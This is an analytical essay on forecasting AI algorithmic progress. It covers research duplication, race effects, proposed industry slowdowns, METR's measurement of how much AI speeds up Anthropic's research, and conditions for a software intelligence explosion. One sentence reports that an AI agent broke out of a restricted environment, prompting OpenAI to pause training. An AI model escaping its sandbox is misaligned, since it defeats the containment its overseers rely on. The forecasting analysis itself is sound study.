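The standard economic model of a patent race helps explain why λ is hard to estimate. Suppose a team has a constant chance each month of finding a new method, and would take two years on average. If an equally capable second team works independently, the first success comes after one year on average. Doubling the number of teams doubles the pace, so λ is 1. If both teams try the same idea and fail for the same reason, the second adds nothing and λ is 0. AI companies read many of the same papers and hire similar people, so their attempts are probably far from independent.

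*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping chip density doubling on schedule took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing about 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, so r is about 5. The same r could come from a high λ with ideas that become harder to find fairly quickly, or a low λ with ideas that become harder to find slowly, so the increase in researchers isn't an estimate of duplication.

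In a crash programme, a government can save time by paying for several approaches at once. The Manhattan Project built plants for several methods of enriching uranium, and reactors to make plutonium, because nobody knew which approach would work first. This cost far more than choosing the right method at the start would have, but testing the methods one after another would have taken longer.

Neither Manhattan nor Apollo provides a value for λ, because nobody ran the same project with half the money. Both are famous successes that had a definite goal and fairly well understood physics. The American "war on cancer", which began in 1971, had much weaker scientific foundations and did not produce the general cure many people hoped for. HLMI is a less definite goal than a Moon landing, so the comparison with Apollo is probably too optimistic.

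Spending on crash programs also tends not to last. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing. A forecaster who expects a state project should therefore estimate both how high its funding would rise and when it would level off or fall.

Very large increases in research probably bring smaller returns than modest ones. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers might be limited, as human teams are, by how well they can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A λ of 0.5 is a reasonable central value for a doubling of inputs, with 0.8 for a gradual expansion and 0.3 for a crash programme. These values are judgements, since no study has measured λ for AI directly.

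### Counting the race twice

The most serious mistake is to add a race factor to a trend measured while developers were already racing, because this counts the race twice. The adjustment made sense in 2021, when the team was looking ahead to a possible race, but progress measured from 2023 onwards already includes the race's effect.

The capability-index rate of sixfold a year comes from recent models, so it already reflects the race between developers. If a forecaster raises its exponential growth rate by 41%, as if a race were about to double inputs, the result is 12.6-fold a year, which makes the projected gain over five years 41 times as large. This adjustment wrongly treats the race as new and a temporary rise in growth as permanent.

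Compute-based extrapolation makes it easy to double count in a different way. If a race doubles compute, an exponent of 0.74 already raises efficiency 1.67-fold. Multiplying this by the full twofold long-run gain from the research equation gives a 3.3-fold gain, but that equation implies only a twofold gain when compute and staff both double and r is 1.

Staff and compute grew together in the past, so the fitted exponent already reflects some of the benefit of hiring. Only staff growth beyond what usually accompanies the same growth in compute needs a separate adjustment.

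| Projection method | Race effects already in the baseline | What the forecaster may still add |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, with a rate from 2012 to 2023 | Little of the present race | The effect of faster growth in inputs since then |
| Over time, with a rate from 2023 onwards | The race so far | A change in how intense the race is |
| With compute | Extra compute, if the compute forecast assumes a race | Unusual growth in staff, and changes in secrecy or duplication |
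| From research inputs | Extra staff and compute, if the input forecasts assume a race | Changes in secrecy or duplication |

Most forecasts made now should therefore use a race factor of 1, meaning no adjustment. A larger factor makes sense if the forecaster expects something new, such as a state project that adds to private research. The factor could fall below 1 if developers become more secretive without spending more, or if they agree to slow down.

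### Agreed limits as a downward adjustment

The 2021 model does not allow for budget cuts before HLMI. The team thought cuts were plausible but expected budgets to recover in time. A forecaster who takes an agreed slowdown seriously has to add it as a separate scenario. Proposals from late 2026 give some idea of what such a slowdown might involve.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He asked for independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination among democratic countries, then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

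Anthropic has since taken smaller steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, though Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90.

The 14-day rule probably has very little effect on efficiency, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose the old model makes research 1.5 times as fast as unaided work and the new one makes it 1.8 times as fast. Two weeks without the new model would delay progress by about 2.3 days, and 90 days without it would delay progress by 15 days.

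Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h near a precipice in fog. He supposes that reaching a critical level of capability might take six more generations of Claude. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, six 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks, while six 90-day waits would add about a year and a half. The 90-day rule could give Amodei the time he hopes for only if new models were doing nearly all the research.

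The six-week delay is a larger step, but work on algorithms can continue while a training run is on hold. If that work also stopped for the six weeks, algorithmic efficiency would be about 19% lower than planned, assuming it otherwise grows sixfold a year. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from capability teams to safety and security work, and that more than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. These moves could reduce research input for longer than the delay lasts.

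If rivals keep their pace, a delay at one company can't postpone the first HLMI by more than that company's lead. For example, if the leader stops for six weeks and its nearest rival is four weeks behind, the first HLMI arrives at most four weeks later. The rival may slow slightly without the leader's results to copy, but it may also gain staff and investors.

OpenAI therefore wants common rules. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that in September it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent broke out of a restricted environment. OpenAI proposed shared limits on capability that could rise as safeguards improved. It did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, so the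 proposal can't yet be quantified.

A forecaster should also model a limit on capability differently from a limit on research, as a delay to the date of HLMI instead of a lower rate of algorithmic progress. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a version of pretraining loss. A company that had reached the limit could still look for algorithms that reach the same loss with less compute. Efficiency would keep rising and the compute needed for HLMI would keep falling, even while the limit prevented the company from training it.

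Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting research more directly, by limiting the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. They would count doubtful cases as capabilities work so that companies can't avoid the limit by relabelling their research. If such a limit halved all research inputs, the growth rate would at first fall to 81% of its old value if λ is 0.3, 71% if λ is 0.5, and 57% if λ is 0.8. If it halved compute but not staff, the rate would fall only to 79%, assuming compute has a weight of two-thirds and λ is 0.5.

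The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, which would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using current, safe AI applications. Under it, a forecaster might set the rate of frontier progress close to zero, allowing for some secret research and for the chance that the agreement collapses.

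Rivals' willingness to accept any of these limits depends partly on how far apart they are. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap is within a middle range. The model doesn't show whether a gap of six to twelve months between the United States and China falls within that range. Such a pact could also speed up progress on the technologies the two sides still share.

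Because agreement is so uncertain, the forecaster should give each kind of limit a probability and simulate it separately. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a binding agreement will hold research inputs constant from two years from now, and that inputs and efficiency would otherwise double every year. With λ and β both at 0.5, efficiency under the agreement rises about 17-fold over five years instead of 32-fold, and takes 7.3 years to reach 32-fold. One in five simulations should use this slower path, and the rest the faster one.

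## Measuring how much AI already speeds up AI research

The 2021 rule's last upward adjustment is for pre-HLMI AI that speeds up the research. Claude already writes much of Anthropic's code, so some of that speed-up has already happened, and a forecaster has to measure it before projecting how it will grow. Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 range from 1.1x to 12x, mostly because people have measured different things.

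### Four quantities

Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week coding and the other half planning experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. An AI assistant quadruples her speed on coding tasks. Her usual week's work now takes 25 hours, so she can do 1.6 times as much in 40 hours. That 1.6 is her researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies her useful output. If the assistant also writes twice as many lines as she would have for the same job, her code output, measured in lines, rises 3.2-fold.

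The research speed-up is the factor by which the whole pace of AI progress rises. It is smaller than any of these because she and her colleagues share a limited supply of chips for experiments. If the pace is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55, as in the model Tadepalli used, a 1.6-fold uplift for everyone makes research about 1.3 times as fast. The effect of one assistant can therefore be measured as 4, 3.2, 1.6 or 1.3, and only the last is close to the figure needed for a forecast.

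### From code output to research speed-up

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might imply for research:

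1. Treat a researcher's output as Y = K^c·O^(1−c), where K is code, O is all other work and c is the share of time spent coding before AI. This is the Cobb-Douglas form again.
2. Multiply K by 8 and leave O unchanged. If c is 0.5, output rises by the square root of 8, so researcher uplift is 2.83.
3. Raise the uplift to the power of 0.55, an exponent suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The research speed-up is 1.77.

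By the same formula, doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

Kwa found that the result of the second step hardly depends on how easily code can replace other work. If the two are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, researchers shift their time away from coding, and an eightfold rise in code implies that AI makes each hour of coding 23 times as productive, for an uplift of 2.75. If they are substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, and the same rise implies only a 4.8-fold gain per hour, for an uplift of 2.91. The two uplifts are similar partly by luck, because the elasticity has little effect when code output rises about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

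The share of time spent coding matters much more. Kwa used one half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked considered reasonable, and he acknowledged that a fuller analysis should vary this share.

| Share of time spent coding before AI | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| 50% | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 70% | 4.29 | 2.23 |

Developers may also write more lines of code for the same work when they use AI. In an early-2025 METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI as on tasks where they could not. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise in real output. If AI also helps less with difficult, high-stakes code than with routine code, uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08, and the research speed-up falls to between 1.4 and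 1.5.

Kwa doubts that wordy code explains much more than that. Code per person at Anthropic rose to 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, then to 5.8 times, and then to 8 times. AI was probably already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch from human to AI coding style can't account for most of the later growth.

Low-value code is harder to rule out. Kwa's colleagues at METR now have AI build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. The model allows for this only if people stop adding code once their time would be better spent elsewhere. They may continue past that point because coding with AI is fun or their employer encourages it.

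However, the calculation could also understate the uplift, because it assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.22 instead of 2.83. After weighing these factors, Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, or a speed-up of about 1.66 using the same exponent. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

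The exponent can also be read in two ways. Kwa compares his 1.77 with Anthropic's threshold for its overall pace of progress, while Tadepalli applies the same formula only to software progress, which excludes growth in training compute. If Tadepalli's reading is right, and training compute supplies half of all progress and keeps growing as before, a 1.77-fold speedup in software progress makes overall progress only about 1.39 times as fast.

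### Trials, surveys and spending on AI

A randomised trial measures speed on a task directly. In its early 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks 16 open-source developers could use AI for. AI made the developers about 20% slower, though they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

The tools were much weaker then, and some of the developers had little experience with them, so the result is a poor guide to today's assistants. But it is strong evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR later found that it could no longer run such a trial because developers disliked working without AI so much.

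Surveys are the usual substitute. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased the speed of their work and, separately, its value. The two can differ because someone who has AI build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved a week of work, but the dashboard may add little to the project. The median answers were a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how METR worded the question about value. Under one of those wordings, respondents estimated a twofold gain in value for March 2026 and, looking back, a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025.

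Value is closer to researcher uplift, so the lower numbers are the relevant ones, and even they may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public results of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value of their work. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample also leans towards people interested in the subject.

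Anthropic's staff give higher estimates. In March 2026, they reported a median fourfold gain in output. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in October, in which staff voted by emoji that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. It had also objected to the sample size and question framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, and concluded that the answers revealed little about the overall level of risk (METR, 2026).

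Spending on AI can at least be measured. OpenAI has published a chart of how much AI its own researchers use. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the anonymous commenter dprkay estimates from the chart that daily use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, reaching $7,500. That would be nearly $2 million over a working year, although dprkay suspects that the chart uses the prices customers pay and that the true cost is about a tenth as much.

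Such data show that researchers find the tools worth using, but not how much more research gets done, because a company may spend twice as much on AI for a small gain in results. The data are more useful for estimating how much research compute the assistants take away from experiments.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR measured how quickly the models improved and then examined how much of the change AI caused. Donors fund METR, which takes no payment from AI companies but accepts access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

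Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models, which they could place on the same timeline as public ones by using the date when most employees got access. They did not ask to try the unreleased models themselves.

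The main measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI capabilities index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is too narrow for forecasting because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case 1.9 is too high, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

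Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Their judgement also drew on other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. The redacted material includes direct estimates of algorithmic progress, which a forecaster of efficiency would want. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but conceded that the redactions made them harder to check.

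### A jump or a steeper slope

The estimate that the rate of progress rose 1.9 times assumes that the trend's slope changed in October 2025 and has stayed constant since. The trend could instead have jumped once, when Anthropic built its first Mythos model, and then continued at about the same slope as before. A jump would raise every later forecast but not the rate of progress.

The public models are consistent with either a jump alone or a steeper slope. Anthropic's unreleased models make a jump alone unlikely, because they continue the steeper line. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding them raised the estimated change of slope from about 1.7 to 1.9.

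The data could also reflect both a one-time jump and a steeper slope. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a new slope afterwards, and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raises this to 1.69. These are quick fits to a few points with wide error bars, but they suggest that a forecaster who projects a slope 1.9 times the old one for several years may be mistaking part of a one-time jump for a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

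A better AI assistant helps researchers immediately, but its effect on scores appears only after they finish training the next model. dprkay guesses that this delay is three to six months longer for pretraining than for later stages of training. The October 2026 scores therefore partly reflect AI assistance from the spring, and the current research speed-up could be higher than the index implies.

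### Why training compute is an unlikely cause

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It had access to Anthropic's figures for training compute in each area, including pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Because the index rises with the logarithm of compute, compute that grows by a constant percentage adds the same number of points every year. Compute can make the line steeper only by growing faster than before. Suppose it had been growing fivefold a year and supplied half of the index's rise. It would then have had to grow about 90-fold in a year to produce a 1.9-fold acceleration without any change in the pace of algorithmic progress. Growth on that scale is very hard to believe, given Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

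The argument doesn't apply to a single run that was unusually large for its date, which could have produced a jump at Mythos. It also doesn't apply to research compute.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It called this judgement subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no agreed view. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described early signs that it soon might.

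METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. This fits what Anthropic said about Mythos, whose gains it attributed to human research. In the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, Anthropic judged that AI's help was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace, and that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgement.

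OpenAI's similar change of slope in 2024 is a reason to doubt the 80%, because coding agents were too weak then to be a plausible cause. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's later change needs a different explanation. METR had Anthropic's internal figures on reinforcement learning, so it may have seen evidence that answers this, but any such evidence isn't public.

Some of the acceleration may also come from extra research compute. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so their company has a strong reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli argues that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Suppose AI makes researchers 2.5 times as productive and research compute also grows by a factor of 2.5, so that software progress is 2.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, the productivity gain alone would have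 made progress 1.66 times as fast, which is 44% of the acceleration.

Arguably, AI also caused the company to buy the chips, but a forecast should count them only once. If the projection already includes rapid growth in research compute, the adjustment for AI should cover only the uplift to labour.

Faster progress also doesn't prove that research inputs rose. Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if AI, hiring and experiments explain less of the acceleration, a given amount of research must be producing more progress than it used to. That would be a reason to raise the estimate of returns to research without changing the adjustment for AI.

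### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported

Anthropic's own estimate was already close to METR's. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from the private version of the report to calculate a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

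The difference matters because Anthropic has committed to a threshold that is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company that would face obligations at a twofold speedup has some reason to prefer a method that gives 1.9, so a forecaster should use the underlying estimates and ignore whether they cross the threshold.

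Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. When one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, the company attributed the result to more compute and organisational investment.

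At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The measured index is better evidence than this general remark. Google DeepMind may have started to benefit later than Anthropic, or it may use its assistants less effectively. Either way, Google DeepMind's report shows that AI can write most of a company's code without visibly changing the pace of its research.

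### From a faster index to algorithmic efficiency

When the index rises twice as fast and compute grows as before, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, because they supply only part of the rise. If compute supplied a share s of the old growth, and the index now rises R times as fast, the contribution from everything else has grown by a factor of

(R − s)/(1 − s)

With R at 2, this gives an algorithmic acceleration of 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the old growth and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the uplift from this range. If labour and research compute are equally important, the uplift must be the square of the algorithmic acceleration, so a two- to threefold acceleration implies an uplift between 4 and 9. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries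 sooner, and researchers then need ever more help to keep the new pace.

The table applies the same reasoning, without Cotra's last step, to METR's estimates. It assumes that compute accounted for half of the old growth, that AI caused 80% of the extra progress, and that the pace of algorithmic progress scales with labour to the power of 0.55.

| METR's estimate of the index's acceleration | Acceleration of algorithmic progress | Acceleration due to AI | Researcher uplift required |
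|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 1.64 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 (main analysis) | 2.8 | 2.44 | 5.1 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 4.8 | 4.04 | 12.7 |

Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 for uplift matches the second row, and the Slack polls roughly match the last. The polls are weak evidence, because self-reports have been far off before. Kwa's figure is based on code that Anthropic wrote in the spring and covers only help with coding, so the true uplift may well have been higher by October. Together, the code data and the index suggest something between the second and third rows.

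"Algorithmic progress" in the table means everything except training compute, and some of it would not lower the compute needed for HLMI. For example, models may score higher because they use more computation on each answer, or because developers bought more training problems that resemble the benchmarks. METR's finding covers tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, and METR cautioned that the link to wider real-world ability is uncertain. Scores on several of the benchmarks are also close to the maximum, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

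dprkay notes that the index may tend towards straight lines whatever the underlying progress looks like, because researchers design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to benchmarks.

### Choosing a figure for the forecast

A forecaster should start from the acceleration of a capability index, subtract the part due to training compute, and then estimate how much of the remainder AI caused. The index is imperfect, but it measures results. Code output is the best cross-check, because Anthropic counts it directly and the assumptions for converting it into a research speedup are easy to vary. Speed on a task and spending on AI are too indirect to use alone.

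Better data may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The share of research performed by AI would not by itself show how much AI speeds up research, because AI could do most of the work while the remaining human tasks or a shortage of chips limited progress. Figures on compute would help separate AI's contribution from the effect of running more experiments.

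The second row of the table is a reasonable central case for now. It puts AI's effect on algorithmic progress at about 1.6, with 1.2 as a low case and 2.4 as a high one. The underlying estimate of 1.4 depends less on whether Anthropic had an unusually slow period before late 2025, and Google DeepMind's report is a reason not to apply Anthropic's main figure to every developer. A forecaster who thinks Anthropic will build HLMI first and that its models are less tuned to benchmarks could use 2.4 as the central case.

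These factors multiply the exponential growth rate, so a baseline of sixfold a year becomes about 19-fold with a factor of 1.64 and 79-fold with a factor of 2.44. The 79-fold figure is above the 2-fold to 50-fold range that Anson Ho gave for all improvements in training. Either the earlier baseline was lower than sixfold, or some of the rise in the index came from something other than training efficiency.

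As with a race, the right adjustment for AI's help depends on which models the baseline rate was fitted to. The sixfold rate comes from models released before the change in late 2025, so a forecaster can add a factor for AI to it. A rate fitted to later models already includes some of that help, so the forecaster should add only further growth in AI's help.

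## Projecting the speed-up as AI takes over more research

AI's contribution to research is unlikely to stay at a factor of 1.6. Better algorithms make AI researchers more capable and reduce the compute they need, so the same chips do more research, which leads to even better algorithms. A forecaster needs to know whether this loop weakens or speeds up with each round.

### The condition for acceleration

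Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both outcomes with invented numbers. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. At first, the chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months. Progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

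If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. Taken literally, this extrapolation makes efficiency infinite after eight months. Some physical limit would stop the growth first, but perhaps only after a very large gain.

The research equation gives the dividing line. With labour as the only input, efficiency grows at the rate θ·A^(−β)·L^λ. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the usual next step, which is to make AI labour proportional to efficiency: L = K·A, where K is the compute available for running AI researchers. Substituting this gives

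(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·K^λ·A^(λ−β)

With K fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if r, which is λ/β, is above 1. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls.

The assumption that L = K·A is exactly right only if A measures how efficiently a developer can run a model of a given ability. Most estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train one. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that more efficient training produces more capable AI researchers rather than more of them, and nobody knows how many extra researchers a given gain in capability is worth.

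### Estimates from past progress

The returns to human research give a rough idea of r before AI does all the work. Forethought took most of its estimates from Epoch AI, which compared growth in efficiency with growth in research effort.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
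| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the weakest. It comes from dividing a typical 28% yearly improvement in algorithms by 7% yearly growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most programmers don't work on improving algorithms.

Forethought argued that such figures leave out improvements after the main training run and new capabilities, each of which might double r, so its best guess was 1 to 4. For a world with fixed hardware, where researchers would no longer get more compute for experiments every year, it cut this to between 0.5 and 2, a range compatible with either outcome.

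In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill made new estimates, measuring research effort by published papers. Their central values for three branches of AI were between 1.2 and 1.9. Language models were the only branch whose whole 90% interval was above 1, at 1.07 to 3.21.

Chan and colleagues calculated how these values would affect the pace of progress. Averaged over the three branches, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before (2^(−0.39)). If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

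But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, even though duplicated work should make the increase smaller. With r unchanged, the calculation gives 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. Whether progress accelerates depends only on r, but how quickly it accelerates depends on λ and β separately.

These timings leave out any jump at the moment of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day's worth of research. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

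### Compute as a second input

Human researchers achieved these returns while their supply of compute was growing rapidly. To see what happens without that growth, use the Cobb-Douglas form for research input, I = E^γ·L^(1−γ), and hold research compute E fixed. AI labour still grows in proportion to A, but it now has an exponent of only (1−γ)λ. The condition for acceleration becomes

(1−γ)·r > 1

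If compute has a weight of two-thirds, r has to exceed 3. At the low end of Ho and Whitfill's range for compute's share of research spending (59%), r has to exceed 2.4, and at the high end (75%), it has to exceed 4.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from laboratory data. They used growth rates in natural logarithms, so that 1.1 a year means a threefold rise:

1. OpenAI's research input grew at 1.15 a year after late 2022, which is the 3.2-fold growth calculated earlier from its staff and compute spending.
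2. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, so r is 1.1 divided by 1.15, or 0.96.
3. With compute fixed, only a third of that return remains, or 0.32.

The same cut lowers their estimates based on published papers to between 0.4 and 0.63. With returns in this range, AI that did all the research would speed up progress at first, but the speed-up would fade unless the supply of chips kept growing. Whitfill and Wu left open whether compute and labour are complements. If they are, the return falls further as AI labour grows.

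### Cheaper experiments and larger training runs

Davidson argues that better algorithms let researchers run experiments with less compute. This is a good objection to treating the supply of experiments as fixed, but it does little to raise the 0.32. Better algorithms also reduced the compute experiments needed in the past, and Ho and Whitfill compared efficiency with raw compute and staff, so the measured return already includes whatever researchers gained from this.

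The argument is stronger if AIs doing research would use compute better than people have. They might rely more on small tests, such as the runs from which OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties with less than a thousandth as much compute. AIs might also concentrate on work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts and tools. Either change would lower γ, and with it the value that r has to reach.

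In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho made two corrections to earlier estimates of r. The estimates assumed that software progress was about threefold a year, and he now thinks it is closer to tenfold, which raises r. They also credited researchers with gains that came from using existing ideas in larger training runs and would stop if training compute stopped growing. Excluding those gains lowers r.

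The table applies both corrections to the laboratory calculation. The third row assumes that half of the tenfold gain, measured on a log scale, depended on larger runs, in line with Forethought's estimate for 2017 to 2025.

| Assumption about past progress | Efficiency gain per year | r | Return with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill's original figure | 3-fold | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Ho's newer figure | 10-fold | 2.0 | 0.67 |
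| Newer figure, without gains from larger runs | 3.2-fold | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Break-even | About 30-fold | 3.0 | 1.0 |

The two corrections almost cancel out, but the result is sensitive to how research effort is measured. The highest estimate from published papers is 1.9. Doubling it gives nearly 4, or about 1.3 with compute fixed, which is enough for acceleration.

AI already did some of the research behind the very fast progress of 2026, so putting that progress into this formula while counting only the growth in human staff and chips as inputs would overestimate r.

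Ho ended up thinking a self-sustaining acceleration was less likely than he had before, though he did not rule it out. He estimated about a 15% chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold gain from software in one year. He also noted that limits on training compute may matter less for progress from better data.

### Research that AI can't yet do

The conditions so far assume that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli separates efficiency (how much research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can handle) from capability (the share of research tasks it can handle). Raising efficiency alone eventually stops helping, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research.

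Suppose people must still do 10% of the work, and every project needs each kind of work in fixed proportions. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however cheap AI becomes. If AI takes over nine-tenths of that 10%, the limit rises to a hundred times. The speed-up can therefore keep growing while AI is still taking on new tasks, even if r is low.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for acceleration that also covers partial automation. They ask by what percentage the flow of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%. This percentage is the sum of two effects. The direct effect is that past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The effect through AI is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which do more research. If the sum exceeds 1, progress accelerates without extra staff or chips. In the simple model with full automation, the direct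 effect is 1−β and the effect through AI is λ, so the condition is again that λ exceeds β.

They then converted this into something a company could measure. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch AI capabilities index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimated that each point had raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived. At the recent pace of about 15 points a year, 9% per point compounds to a 3.6-fold rise in productivity in a year, and 15% to an eightfold rise.

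The 9% comes from engineers' reported productivity, which can be badly wrong. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). The figure also seems to have been rising, so its current value is poor evidence about what will happen when AI does most of the research.

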